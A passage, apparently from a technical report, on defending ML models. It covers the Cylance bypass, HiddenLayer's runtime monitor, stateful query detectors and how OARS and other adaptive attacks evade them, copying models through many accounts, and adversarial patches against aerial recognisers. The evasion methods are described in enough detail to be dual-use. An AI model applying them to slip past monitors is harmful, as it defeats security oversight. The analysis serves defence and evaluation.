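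The feasible precautions depend on the system. A bank can train a card-fraud model from scratch using its own records and random numbers. This removes the risk from an outside trainer and leaves poisoned data as the main concern. An armed force can retrain the vehicle recogniser's final layers, but it will probably keep a downloaded base, which it should scan for triggers. A bank that rents a language model over the internet has only black-box access, without the model file or weights. The undetectability proof applies to every model under those conditions, and the bank has to rely on the supplier's own checks and on a runtime monitor, such as HiddenLayer's, to detect triggered inputs as they arrive.

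## Monitoring the queries sent to a running model

In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, which describes a simple way to get malicious programs past a Cylance antivirus product. The product used a neural network to score every program from −1,000 (most harmful) to +1,000 (safest). To find the weakness, Skylight Cyber's researchers extracted the model file from the product and wrote a small program that called the product's own scoring function, so they could score as many files as they liked on their own computer.

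The product turned each file into 7,000 features, many of which depended on the text strings in the file. It also kept a list of known program families that could override the network's classification, including the video game Rocket League. The researchers suspected that the network had learned to treat that game's strings as signs of a safe file, so they copied them to the end of Mimikatz, a hacking tool. Mimikatz still ran, and its score rose from −852 to +999. When the researchers added about 60 kilobytes of the most useful strings, more than once, to 384 malicious files, the product marked 88.54% of them as safe.

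BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, denied that the bypass was universal and said it defeated one component of the product in certain circumstances. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) puts the reported success rate at about 85% and the rate in Cylance's own tests at 50%. The difference matters little to an attacker, who can try another file if the first fails.

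BlackBerry added tamper checks to the parser, which reads the file and extracts its features. It also changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop the game strings but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left an attacker enough freedom to evade detection. In September 2019 Skylight Cyber said the bypass still worked on the home edition, and that it had not been able to check the business edition.

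Chris Sestito and Tanner Burns, who had both worked at Cylance, founded HiddenLayer with James Ballard in March 2022, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek. In Dark Reading's *Startup Aims to Secure AI, Machine Learning Development* (2022), Sestito says that the researchers "interacted with the model enough" to find where it was weakest. HiddenLayer's main product at launch was a monitor for this kind of interaction.

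However, such a monitor would probably have missed the attack that inspired it. Skylight Cyber's researchers ran their search on their own computer, so Cylance's servers would have had no record of it, and anyone who used the finished strings needed to submit only one file. A query monitor works only if the attacker has to send queries through the monitored service, so it could work for a bank that scores payments on its own server but not for an armed force whose drone has been captured.

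### One query through HiddenLayer's monitor

Suppose a bank's software converts a card payment into a feature vector, a list of numbers for details such as the amount, time and merchant. The bank's fraud model takes the vector and returns a score. In the design that Avendano described in 2022, a HiddenLayer program called the client runs alongside the model in the bank's system. A developer can add it with as few as three lines of code. The client sends copies of the vector and score to HiddenLayer's sensor, which runs in the cloud.

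The sensor analyses them together with other traffic, using rules and machine-learning methods that the company does not publish. If it finds something suspicious, it sends an alert to HiddenLayer's dashboard or to a tool such as Splunk, where security staff collect alerts from many systems. The alert contains a category, a description and the number of a tactic in MITRE ATLAS, such as AML.TA0007 for attempts to avoid detection by AI-based security software. An analyst can use the number to look up related techniques, but it is not evidence that the alert is correct. Sestito told Dark Reading that the monitor adds only 1 or 2 milliseconds of delay.

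HiddenLayer receives the vector rather than the original input, and Avendano says the company cannot reconstruct the input from it. This is doubtful for some models. An image classifier's vector is often the picture's pixel values on a different scale, so anyone who has it can display the picture. A payment's vector may contain the amount divided by a constant. Before sending vectors to another company, a bank should have its own engineers try to rebuild customers' data from them.

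A monitor that works from vectors also cannot check whether the software that produced them read the input correctly. The tampering checks that BlackBerry added to Cylance's parser ran before any vector existed. A monitor of vectors could still have detected that a few features had too much weight, as BlackBerry's revised model did.

A vector also leaves out facts that were never made into features. If a cardholder phones to report a stolen card and the fraud model has no feature for such calls, the report won't appear in the data the monitor receives. The monitor also needs a way to link queries from the same person. Sestito mentions network addresses and devices for this, but an attacker with a hundred accounts on a hundred addresses may look like a hundred customers.

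### What HiddenLayer's demonstrations showed

Avendano reports four successful attacks that HiddenLayer's staff carried out with public tools. In one, MalwareRL made small changes to a malicious program without affecting how it worked, submitted it for a score, and learned which changes helped. In another, the One Pixel Attack changed a single pixel in photographs of faces so that a classifier got the person's gender wrong. The staff also used HopSkipJump against the card-fraud model and copied a model with Knockoff Nets.

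Avendano reports that the monitor raised "a flurry of alerts" for MalwareRL. For the other three attacks, Avendano reports no alerts and only explains how a monitor could detect them from nearly identical inputs or unusual traffic.

Avendano gives no detection rate or false alarm rate for any of these attacks. In the demonstrations, the monitor reacted to one standard tool whose user did not try to evade the monitor. A bank would also need to know how many alerts the monitor raises in a normal week with no attack.

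HiddenLayer launched the monitor as Machine Learning Detection and Response and now calls it AI Detection and Response. Arghire (2026) reports in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* that the company will spend part of its new funding on protecting AI coding agents, which are language models that write and run code for a developer. To protect such an agent, a monitor has to examine the text the agent reads and the commands it is about to run. Doing this without access to the customer's original data is hard, so a buyer should ask where HiddenLayer processes the text and how long the company keeps it.

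### Why a search leaves a trail

A series of queries can reveal an attack when no single query does. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) presents one such attack, HopSkipJump. An attacker could use it against the card-fraud model by starting with a small grocery payment that the model accepts and gradually changing that payment to resemble a $400 payment with a stolen card.

The attack repeats three steps. First, it tests points between the two payments, halving the gap each time, until it finds the boundary where the label changes. Then it sends many slightly different versions of that boundary payment to find the best direction to move in. Finally, it takes a large step in that direction and halves the step until the model accepts the result.

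The second step uses most of the queries. If $x_t$ is the current input, the attack picks $n$ random directions $u_i$, moves a small distance $\zeta$ in each, and calculates

$$\text{direction} \approx \frac{1}{\zeta n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\phi(x_t+\zeta u_i)-\bar\phi\big)\,u_i$$

Here $\phi$ is +1 if the model gives the label that the attacker wants and −1 if it doesn't, and $\bar\phi$ is the average over all $n$ answers. Directions that led to the wanted label count positively and the others negatively, so the sum points away from the boundary and into the region where the model gives the wanted label. All $n$ queries are exactly $\zeta$ away from $x_t$, so no two of them are more than $2\zeta$ apart. Ordinary customers would rarely send hundreds of pictures that differ so little.

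### The nearest-neighbour rule

A stateful detector is one that stores earlier queries and compares each new one with them. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, describe the original version, by Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. It converts each picture $x$ into a shorter list of numbers $h(x)$ that is similar for pictures that look alike. It then averages the distances to the $k$ closest queries from the same account:

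$$d_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big\|h(x)-h(x_{(j)})\big\|_2$$

Here $x_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th closest stored query. If the average is below a threshold, the detector bans the account. The original detector uses $k = 50$, so that one or two accidental repeats don't trigger it.

The rule can be tried on the card-fraud model with $k = 3$, a threshold of 0.05 and three invented features. The amount is divided by $1,000 and the time of day by 24 hours, and the merchant has a risk score between 0 and 1. An attacker who is querying a scoring service sends a new payment after four earlier ones:

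| Payment | Amount | Time | Merchant risk | Distance to the new payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.320 | – |
| A | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.020 |
| B | 0.410 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.022 |
| C | 0.400 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 0.028 |
| D | 0.100 | 0.350 | 0.100 | 0.448 |

The three nearest payments are A, B and C, and their average distance from the new payment is about 0.024. That is below 0.05, so the detector flags the new payment. D doesn't affect the result. The attacker can't hide the search by adding unrelated payments unless the detector can store only a few queries and discards the oldest.

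The rule also flags a commuter who buys the same train ticket at 8:00, having bought it at 8:06, 7:54 and 8:12 on earlier days. The amount and merchant are identical, so only the time of day differs, and the average distance is about 0.006. Her payments are closer together than the attacker's. The bank could exempt regular payments, but a thief could then try to make his payments look regular.

A thief with stolen cards creates the opposite problem. If the bank blocks each card after five declined payments, no card reaches 50 queries, and a detector that keeps a separate store for each card won't find enough neighbours. Combining all cards in one store would solve this, but then one customer's coffee purchase would be compared with thousands of others made that morning. The rule suits a scoring service with a limited number of business users much better than the whole stream of card payments.

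### Fingerprints in Blacklight

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector for image classifiers that uses a single store for all accounts, because an attacker can easily open new accounts. That store fills up fast, and the researchers found that comparing one picture directly with a million earlier ones took 23 minutes, so Blacklight compares short fingerprints instead.

To make a fingerprint, Blacklight rounds the picture's values to a few coarse levels, which removes tiny changes, and writes them out as one long row. It then hashes every run of 20 neighbouring values, mixing in a secret random value so that an attacker can't predict the result. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so it has 3,053 overlapping runs. Blacklight keeps only the 50 highest hashes. If a new picture shares more than a set number of these with any earlier picture, Blacklight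 flags both.

Changing one value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so on average it replaces only about a third of one hash out of 50. Two nearly identical pictures therefore have nearly identical fingerprints, while unrelated photographs share very few hashes. In Li and colleagues' sample, consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary pictures. The method depends on this gap, which card payments don't have, as the commuter's tickets show.

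Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image classifiers, with up to 100,000 queries per attack. It detected most attacks within 2 to 6 queries, but took up to about 40 for the Boundary Attack. It flagged over 90% of the queries in all the other attacks. When Blacklight refused to answer flagged queries, the attack success rate fell to 0%, compared with 78–100% for the earlier detector.

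To save space, Blacklight empties its store about once a day. An attacker could send a few queries, wait for the store to empty and continue, but Li and colleagues calculated that even the fastest successful attack would take about three years this way.

### How OARS gets past the detector

Blacklight depends on each run of 20 rounded values staying the same, so an attacker can try to change them. If the attacker adds noise that gives each value a 5% chance of being rounded to a different level, a run of 20 has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of staying the same. Only about 18 of the 50 hashes would then match, and a detector that requires more than 25 matches would not flag the picture.

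Feng and colleagues developed Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), in which an attacker uses the detector's rejections to find out how much noise he needs. He sends a batch of copies of a picture with a medium amount of noise. If the detector rejects too many, he adds more noise to the next batch; otherwise he uses less. By halving the range of possible noise levels each time, he soon finds the lowest level that usually gets through.

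The attacker then runs an ordinary attack such as HopSkipJump with that amount of noise, and replaces any query that the detector still rejects with another random one. He tunes the length of each step in the same way, and stops each search for the boundary before the queries get too close together. Noisier queries make the estimated direction less accurate, so he uses no more noise than necessary. An older method, which disguised queries by rotating or shifting them at random, had failed against Blacklight because it changed the queries either too little to avoid detection or too much to be useful.

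Feng and colleagues added OARS to six attacks and tried them on four detectors, including Blacklight and the original nearest-neighbour detector. With each detector running, the best attack's success rate rose from close to 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. The researchers also altered the detectors to resist OARS, but it still succeeded most of the time.

An attacker using OARS doesn't need to know which detector is running. This weakens one of Avendano's reasons for HiddenLayer's cloud design, that it hides the company's methods from attackers. Security specialists disagree about the value of such secrecy. OARS does, however, need some visible reaction to each query. A monitor that alerts an analyst without refusing the query gives the attacker less to learn from, but it also doesn't stop the attack.

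### Adding the model's answers

The commuter's queries resemble one another as closely as the attacker's do, but the model approves every train ticket with about the same score, while the attacker's scores drift as his search progresses. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses this difference to reduce false alarms. Soft labels are the probabilities that a model gives to each class.

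Their detector works in two phases. Phase 1 is a looser version of Blacklight that groups similar queries and accepts many false alarms. Once a group has at least 15 queries, Phase 2 takes the probability that the model gave, for each of them, to the class it had chosen for the first one. It then tests whether each probability depends on the ones before it, using the Ljung–Box statistic:

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\hat\rho_k^2}{n-k}$$

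where $n$ is the number of queries and $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between the probabilities and the same series shifted by $k$ places. Suppose there are 15 queries and the test uses only a shift of one place. A correlation of 0.7 gives $Q$ = 15 × 17 × 0.49 / 14, or about 8.9. Unrelated values would produce a result that large only about 0.3% of the time. Lee and colleagues set the limit at 2.5%, so the detector flags the group. A correlation of 0.2 gives a $Q$ of about 0.7, which unrelated values exceed 39% of the time, and the group passes.

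The comparison of the two detectors used 100 sequences of each of four types, with 50 queries in each sequence. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged, first for small photographs (CIFAR-10) and then for larger ones (ImageNet). The tuned version of Blacklight used settings chosen for the best overall accuracy.

| Type of sequence | Blacklight, default | Blacklight, tuned | Two-phase method |
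|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
| Unrelated pictures | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| One picture with random noise | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Successive camera images | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

With its default settings, Blacklight flags almost any camera feed as an attack, so it would be useless on a drone's video. Tuning it removes the false alarms, but it then misses about half the attacks. The two-phase method made no errors on the 800 sequences tested.

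That perfect score may not hold outside the laboratory. Lee and colleagues assume that the model's probabilities for successive camera images are unrelated, which may be true of a fixed camera watching a street. But as a drone approaches a lorry and the lorry fills more of the picture, the probability of "lorry" could rise steadily, and Phase 2 might wrongly flag this as an attack. The paper's introduction also gives false positive rates of 0.06 for the new method and 0.42 for Blacklight, but the section on the experiment defines that rate as the share of flagged queries that were legitimate. A bank instead needs to know the share of legitimate queries that the detector would flag.

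Lee and colleagues also found a way past Blacklight that needs far fewer test queries than OARS. They changed one value in each separate run of 20 by exactly one rounding level, so nearly every run contained a change while most of the picture stayed the same. The attacker has to estimate the run length and the rounding level by trial and error. To resist this kind of attack, their own Phase 1 rounds values partly at random.

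### Does evading the new method need too much noise?

Lee and colleagues argue that an attacker can get past their detector only by adding so much noise that the attack becomes pointless. They tested this by running OARS versions of HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack on 20 images from each of the two datasets, with a limit of 50,000 queries. Neither attack succeeded against Phase 1. Both failed against Blacklight on the small images, but on the larger ones HopSkipJump succeeded 35% of the time and the Boundary Attack 55%.

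These results are hard to reconcile with those of Feng and colleagues, who reported almost 100% success against Blacklight on several datasets. The version of OARS in the new test was evidently much weaker, perhaps because of its settings or the limit on queries. An attack that can't beat Blacklight on small photographs is a poor test of a stronger detector. Even without this problem, 20 failures in 20 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

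The paper is also inconsistent about the noise. Lee and colleagues say in their discussion that OARS produced adversarial examples with a great deal of noise, but their results show that it produced none. For HopSkipJump on small photographs, the noise level OARS chose changed each value by up to 13.7 levels out of 256, about twice the 6.5 for Blacklight. On larger photographs, the figures were 17.9 and 8.1. Lee and colleagues add that OARS still underestimated the noise needed because of their random rounding. They don't report how much was needed, so they haven't shown that the amount is excessive.

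The bigger weakness in the argument is that it assumes noise in the test queries must remain in the finished picture. Only the final adversarial example has to look normal to a person. An attacker can use very noisy queries to find the direction he needs, average out the noise over many of them, and apply a small, clean change at the end. He needs extra queries to do this, which may make the attack too slow.

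Lee and colleagues didn't test Phase 2 against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could send the queries for one direction in any order, since HopSkipJump sums the results and the order doesn't affect the sum, or mix two searches together to disguise the trend. The steps between those batches still have to come in order, so the attacker might not be able to hide the trend completely. The two-phase method probably makes an attack harder than Blacklight does, but Lee and colleagues haven't shown how much harder.

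### Detecting attempts to copy a model

Someone copying a model wants answers from across the whole range of inputs, not just around one input, so their queries may be no closer together than a customer's. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) therefore looks at the overall pattern of distances. For each new query, it finds the distance to the nearest earlier query that the model put in the same class. It collects these distances for each user and tests whether they follow a bell curve.

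The distances between an ordinary customer's queries usually follow a bell curve, because many unrelated causes influence what the customer sends. Early copying attacks took a few real examples and made more by shifting each one a fixed amount. If the distances between real examples cluster around 1.0 and an attacker shifts each example by 0.1, the attacker's distances have a second peak at 0.1 and no longer follow a bell curve. Juuti and colleagues report that PRADA, which checks for this change, detected all the copying attacks known at the time without any false alarms.

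Later attacks did not produce such patterns. Knockoff Nets sends real pictures from another collection, and the distances between them also form a bell curve. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, tested PRADA on two such cases. In one, the attacker copied a classifier of handwritten digits by sending it pictures of clothing. In the other, the attacker copied a classifier trained on one set of small photographs by sending it photographs from a different set. PRADA could not separate these queries from legitimate ones. It also struggled with two newer attack methods that need no real data.

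HiddenLayer used the tool Knockoff Nets in its demonstration. The approach Avendano describes differs from PRADA because it compares a user's traffic with what the model normally receives. If a digit classifier suddenly gets thousands of pictures of shirts, they should stand out, even if the distances between them look normal. A more careful attacker would send pictures of digits. Similarly, someone copying a bank's fraud model could send realistic payments from a public dataset, and the main clue would be how many they sent.

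An attacker trying to copy a model can hide the number of queries by spreading them across many accounts. In *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks*, published in February 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that three rival laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which many honest customers would exceed. These figures, which are Anthropic's own, suggest that defenders have to link accounts through payment details, network addresses or similar prompts, and can't rely on the volume from any single user.

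### Responding to suspicious queries

Avendano lists several responses the customer can choose from when the monitor raises an alert. The mildest is a **rate limit**, which caps how many queries a user can send. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the HopSkipJump attack needed 20,000 to 24,000 queries against an undefended model. With a limit of 100 queries a day per account, 22,000 queries would take 220 days from one account but just over two days from 100 accounts. The limit therefore works best where each new account is expensive. Thieves testing stolen cards are already strictly limited if each card costs $20 and survives only five declined payments, but there is almost no such limit on attackers who can open an account with a free email address.

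**Blocking the account** has the same weakness, and it also penalises customers flagged by mistake. Li and colleagues prefer to reject only the suspicious queries, which affects honest users little. But OARS learns from rejections. Feng and colleagues give a simple way to test whether a detector shares its records between accounts. The attacker sends a query repeatedly from one account until the detector rejects it, then sends it from another. If the second account also gets a rejection, the records are shared.

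A service can also **alter its scores**, for example by rounding 0.8132 to 0.8. This takes little computation and defeats attackers who watch for tiny changes in the score. It does nothing against HopSkipJump, which needs only the label, or against a card thief, who sees only whether the payment went through. It also does not prevent copying if the top label stays correct, because the attacker can ignore the scores and train on the labels alone. *D-ADD* concludes that altered scores give almost no protection against this.

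The service could go further and give suspicious users false answers, or send their traffic to a decoy model so that analysts can study the attack. This hides the detector's reaction from OARS for a while, but the attacker may notice if he sends the same query from a clean account and gets a different answer. False answers are also dangerous when the model controls real transactions. For example, a bank could lose money by approving a thief's payment, or strand a commuter by declining her ticket purchase. Li and colleagues also warn that misleading answers require more computation and that the defender might accidentally give the attacker a correct one. Decoys therefore suit a scoring service that no payment depends on, and only after an analyst has checked that the user is probably an attacker.

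## Detecting altered images and sensor data in defence

A query monitor is little use against an enemy on the ground who attacks a drone's vehicle recogniser by changing the scene. The enemy can paint or cover a vehicle, lay a printed pattern on it, or build a decoy with the same shape and heat signature as a real vehicle. An enemy who captures a drone can test patterns against its model for months. The drone's owner sees only the altered scene, so a detector has to find the attack in the images.

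### Tyres on Russian bombers

The best-known case used tyres rather than a calculated pattern. In August 2023 a satellite photographed a Tu-95 bomber at Russia's Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and fuselage, and other aircraft were soon covered the same way. Around that time Ukraine was starting to use cruise missiles that compare an infrared image of the target with stored data in the last stage of flight. Radio jamming doesn't affect this kind of seeker, so the defender has to change what the target looks like.

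The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) reports that a senior US official confirmed this as the purpose of the tyres. The official, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, was speaking at a think-tank event published as CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). Her quoted remark is narrower. She said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". This describes a weakness of the models, but doesn't establish what the Russians intended or that any missile missed because of the tyres.

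Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 didn't settle whether covering aircraft with tyres hinders automatic targeting. Ukrainian video showed drones flying over and under aircraft, some of which were covered with tyres. Experts cited by This Is Tucson thought the tyres might break up the silhouette for an automatic targeting system, or might just be crude protection. The drones had human operators, who can recognise a bomber under tyres, and used AI to fly a pre-planned route if the signal dropped. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, says the drones were also trained to recognise aircraft at a museum in Poltava, but even if that is true, it doesn't show whether the tyres made recognition any worse.

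Other cases rest on inference from photographs. Russia has painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2. It has also blacked out large parts of its Black Sea warships, and The War Zone considers it very likely that this was meant to defeat image matching. Nobody has published a measurement of the paint's effect. Ukraine's wooden copies of HIMARS rocket launchers are at least as likely to have been meant to fool human observers as AI models.

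Moore was mainly concerned about the speed of the response. If an armed force takes six months to retrain its model to recognise tyre-covered aircraft, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. A detector that can't identify what is under the tyres could still help by flagging which images to label first.

### Printed patches

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that an attacker calculates in advance. Because he can't know exactly how the drone will see it, he simulates many views and looks for a pattern that works on average:

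$$\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\,s(A(x,p,t))\,\big]$$

Here $A(x,p,t)$ is picture $x$ with patch $p$ pasted in as it would appear in view $t$, a random combination of distance, angle and light. The score $s$ is the recogniser's confidence that the vehicle is there. The attacker changes the patch step by step, using gradients from his substitute model, until the average confidence is low.

Researchers can test an adversarial patch digitally, by pasting it into stored images, or physically, by printing it and photographing it on a real object. Den Hollander and colleagues used digital tests in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (2020) and found that a patch could prevent the detection of a whole aircraft while covering only a small part of it. For *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), Du and colleagues put printed patches on and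 around real cars, photographed the cars from above, and reported a significant drop in the detector's performance.

Distance limits such attacks because the patch fills fewer pixels in the image. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, a patch one metre square fills 10 by 10 pixels. At 30 centimetres per pixel, roughly the detail of the best commercial satellite images, it fills about 3 by 3, and hardly any of the pattern is left. The attacker then needs a much larger patch, which a human analyst may notice. Shadow, dust and rain also change the colours the attacker calculated for the patch.

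*APRICOT* (Braunegg et al., 2020) is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of 60 printed patches in public places. The patches were designed to make a recogniser report an object that wasn't there. Natural changes in distance, angle and light made this hard, but some patches still worked, occasionally even on models that the attacker had not used to design them. A patch's success rate in a digital test is therefore best treated as an upper limit on its success rate outdoors.

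### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar makes a picture from the echoes of radio pulses sent by a moving aircraft or satellite, so it works at night and through cloud. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points where metal edges and corners reflect the pulses back. Many published attacks on radar recognition change the pixels of the finished picture, which requires access that an enemy on the ground doesn't have.

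An attacker could place metal reflectors near a vehicle to mislead a system that recognises it from radar images. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng et al., 2022) restricted the attack to changes that extra reflecting points could produce, and calculated where to put them. This is closer to a physical attack, but the test was still a calculation on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of mostly Soviet-made vehicles. A real reflector would have to be placed to within a fraction of a metre, and its echo changes as the aircraft carrying the radar moves. The evidence for physical attacks on radar recognition is therefore weaker than for printed patches.

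### Do the model's internal features look unusual?

The first family of detectors examines an image's features, the numbers that a network computes from the image shortly before it gives its answer. The features of clean images tend to fall in certain regions of the space of possible features. An attack that forces a wrong answer may push an image's features outside these regions, even if the image looks normal.

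Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, apply this idea to vision-language models, which convert images and captions into the same kind of feature list so that a user can search pictures by typing a description. For each new image, GeoDetect takes a random batch of 64 or 128 clean images and measures the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ from the new image's features to those of its $k$ nearest neighbours. It can then compute either of two scores:

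$$\text{k-NN} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j \qquad\qquad \text{LID} = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

The k-NN score is the average distance from an image to its nearest neighbours. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) depends on how those distances are spread. An image with four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 has an LID of about 1.7. If the distances are 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the LID is about 12.5. It is higher because the image has no close neighbours and several at nearly the same distance, which is typical of a point that lies off to one side of the clean data. Two other scores measure the density of clean images around the new one and its Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average clean image after adjusting for how much clean images vary in each direction.

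On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the k-NN score reached an AUC of 0.997 for one version of the CLIP model. At a detection rate of 95%, the false alarm rate was 1.6%. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 256. But the result depended heavily on the model and the attack. ALBEF combines image and text in a further stage, and an attack on that stage cut the AUC to 0.52, about the same as guessing. The k-NN score uses only the image features, which this attack had evidently left close to normal.

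Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who includes the detector's score in the attack calculation to find a change that fools the model and keeps the score low. The AUC values below are for attacks on images in Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs.

| Model | k-NN, ordinary attack | k-NN, adaptive attack | LID, ordinary attack | LID, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
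| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| ALBEF | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| TCL | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

k-NN was close to guessing on two of the four models, so the researchers' description of GeoDetect as robust under these attacks is hard to accept for that method. LID's worst AUC was 0.32, which means it usually rated altered images as more normal than clean ones. It did much better on COCO, another set of captioned photographs, where its AUC stayed between 0.84 and 0.95.

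Even the better figures may overstate the detector's performance. In some tests on ALBEF and TCL, LID detected the adaptive attack more easily than the ordinary one, with the AUC rising from 0.74 to 0.90 in one case. A competent attacker would have gone back to the ordinary attack, so the adaptive attack was probably not as strong as it could have been. Part of the change may also come from the settings, because the two tests used different batch sizes and numbers of neighbours for these models.

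### Does the answer survive small changes?

A second family of detectors relies on the fragility of many adversarial examples. The attacker has usually pushed the image just across a decision boundary, so a slight blur or shift may push it back, whereas a clean image normally keeps its label. In feature squeezing, a simple detector of this type, the defender runs the model on the original image $x$ and on a slightly simplified copy $x'$, then adds up the differences between the two sets of class probabilities:

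$$d(x) = \sum_{c}\big|\,p_c(x)-p_c(x')\,\big|$$

Suppose a picture shows a launcher, but the recogniser assigns probabilities of 0.85 to lorry, 0.10 to launcher and 0.05 to tank. After a mild blur, the probabilities are 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10. The differences are 0.65, 0.60 and 0.05, which add up to a $d$ of 1.30. For a real lorry whose probabilities barely change, $d$ might be 0.08. The defender uses clean images to choose a threshold between such values.

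Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) use a more elaborate version in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*. Their detector measures how strongly an image matches each of 70 general text prompts, covering subjects such as vehicles, animals and food. It repeats this for three copies of the image, altered with small shifts, mild blur and changes to properties such as contrast, and records how much the strength of each match changes. A small network uses these changes and other statistics about the matches to classify the image as suspect or not.

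Stability was the most useful addition. On small photographs (CIFAR-10), at a 5% false alarm rate, the detector caught 74% of attacks with the basic match statistics alone, 88% with stability added, and 93% with every measurement. When the attacker took the detector into account, its average AUC was 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on STL-10, another set of photographs. The four scores that GeoDetect uses averaged between 0.65 and 0.75 in the same test. Vashagh and Razavi-Far were testing their own method against a rival's, but these lower scores are consistent with the drop in GeoDetect's own results.

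Consistency checks, which compare a model's answers on slightly altered copies of an image, are likely to be weakest against the physical attacks that matter most in defence. Printed patches are designed to work across many distances, angles and lighting conditions. A patch that survives a change from 100 to 150 metres will probably also survive a mild blur, so the model will give the same wrong answer for every copy. The checks would also miss the disguise on a tyre-covered bomber, because shifting the image by two pixels leaves the tyres in view.

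### Judging a batch of images with USAD

The detectors above judge one image at a time. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a batch of recent images differs, as a group, from a trusted set of clean ones. Irregularities too small to show that a single image was altered can become detectable across ten or fifty images.

USAD combines the ideas of both families. Its first statistic, variance discrepancy, measures how widely the features of a batch are spread. The program computes the similarity of every pair of images on a scale where identical features score 1 and very different ones score close to 0. The spread $V$ is 1 minus the average similarity, and the statistic is the squared difference between the clean set $X$ and the new batch $Y$:

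$$\text{VD} = \big(V(X)-V(Y)\big)^2$$

If the average similarity is 0.60 in the clean set and 0.45 in the batch, the spreads are 0.40 and 0.55, and VD is 0.0225.

The second statistic, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), is a stability check. The program adds random noise to several copies of each image, computes the features of each copy, and records in a covariance matrix how much the features vary and which of them vary together. It then measures how much the batch's matrices differ from those of the clean set. USAD combines the two statistics and gives less weight to information they share.

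To set the threshold, the program mixes the clean set and the batch, divides them at random into two groups, and computes the combined statistic again. It repeats this many times. If the real batch gives a higher value than 95% of the random divisions, the program raises an alarm. This permutation test keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% for any batch that comes from the same source as the clean set.

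The main experiments used CIFAR-10 photographs, with changes of up to 4 levels out of 256 in each pixel. The table gives the share of altered batches that each statistic detected, first for an ordinary attack and then for one designed to keep that statistic low.

| Images in the batch | VD | PCD | USAD (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% / 19% | 49% / 39% | 100% / 82% |
| 20 | 100% / 33% | 83% / 71% | 100% / 99.8% |
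| 50 | 100% / 61% | 100% / 91% | 100% / 100% |

An older batch test, SAMMD, detected only 29% of ordinary attacks with ten images. The results against adaptive attacks are also stronger than GeoDetect's, perhaps because an attacker can fairly easily bring the overall spread back to normal but has more difficulty making each image stable while still fooling the model.

However, every image in those batches was altered, an assumption that favours the detector. When an ordinary attack altered only 10 of 50 images, USAD detected 35% of the batches, and VD alone detected 78%. An enemy who hides one lorry among many ordinary vehicles will be closer to this case. USAD also can't identify which images in a batch are suspect, although Zhou and colleagues suggest a way to rank them for closer inspection.

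The detector would probably also raise an alarm on drone video of an empty field. Fifty successive frames of one field are much more alike than fifty images from a varied clean set, and VD counts an unusually low spread as a difference, just as it does a high one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes can set off the test and that the clean set has to represent the conditions of use, though they report that in one such case the statistics still separated harmless batches from attacks. Even when the guarantee holds, a 5% false alarm rate is high for a camera. At 30 frames a second there are 2,160 batches of 50 in an hour, so the guarantee allows 108 false alarms.

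USAD also needs the model's internal features. A runtime monitor that receives only the model's inputs and outputs, as in HiddenLayer's 2022 design, can't compute either statistic unless the customer supplies those features.

### Searching for a patch

A third family looks for one small region that has too much influence on the answer. SentiNet, which Chou and colleagues proposed in 2018, does this in four steps:

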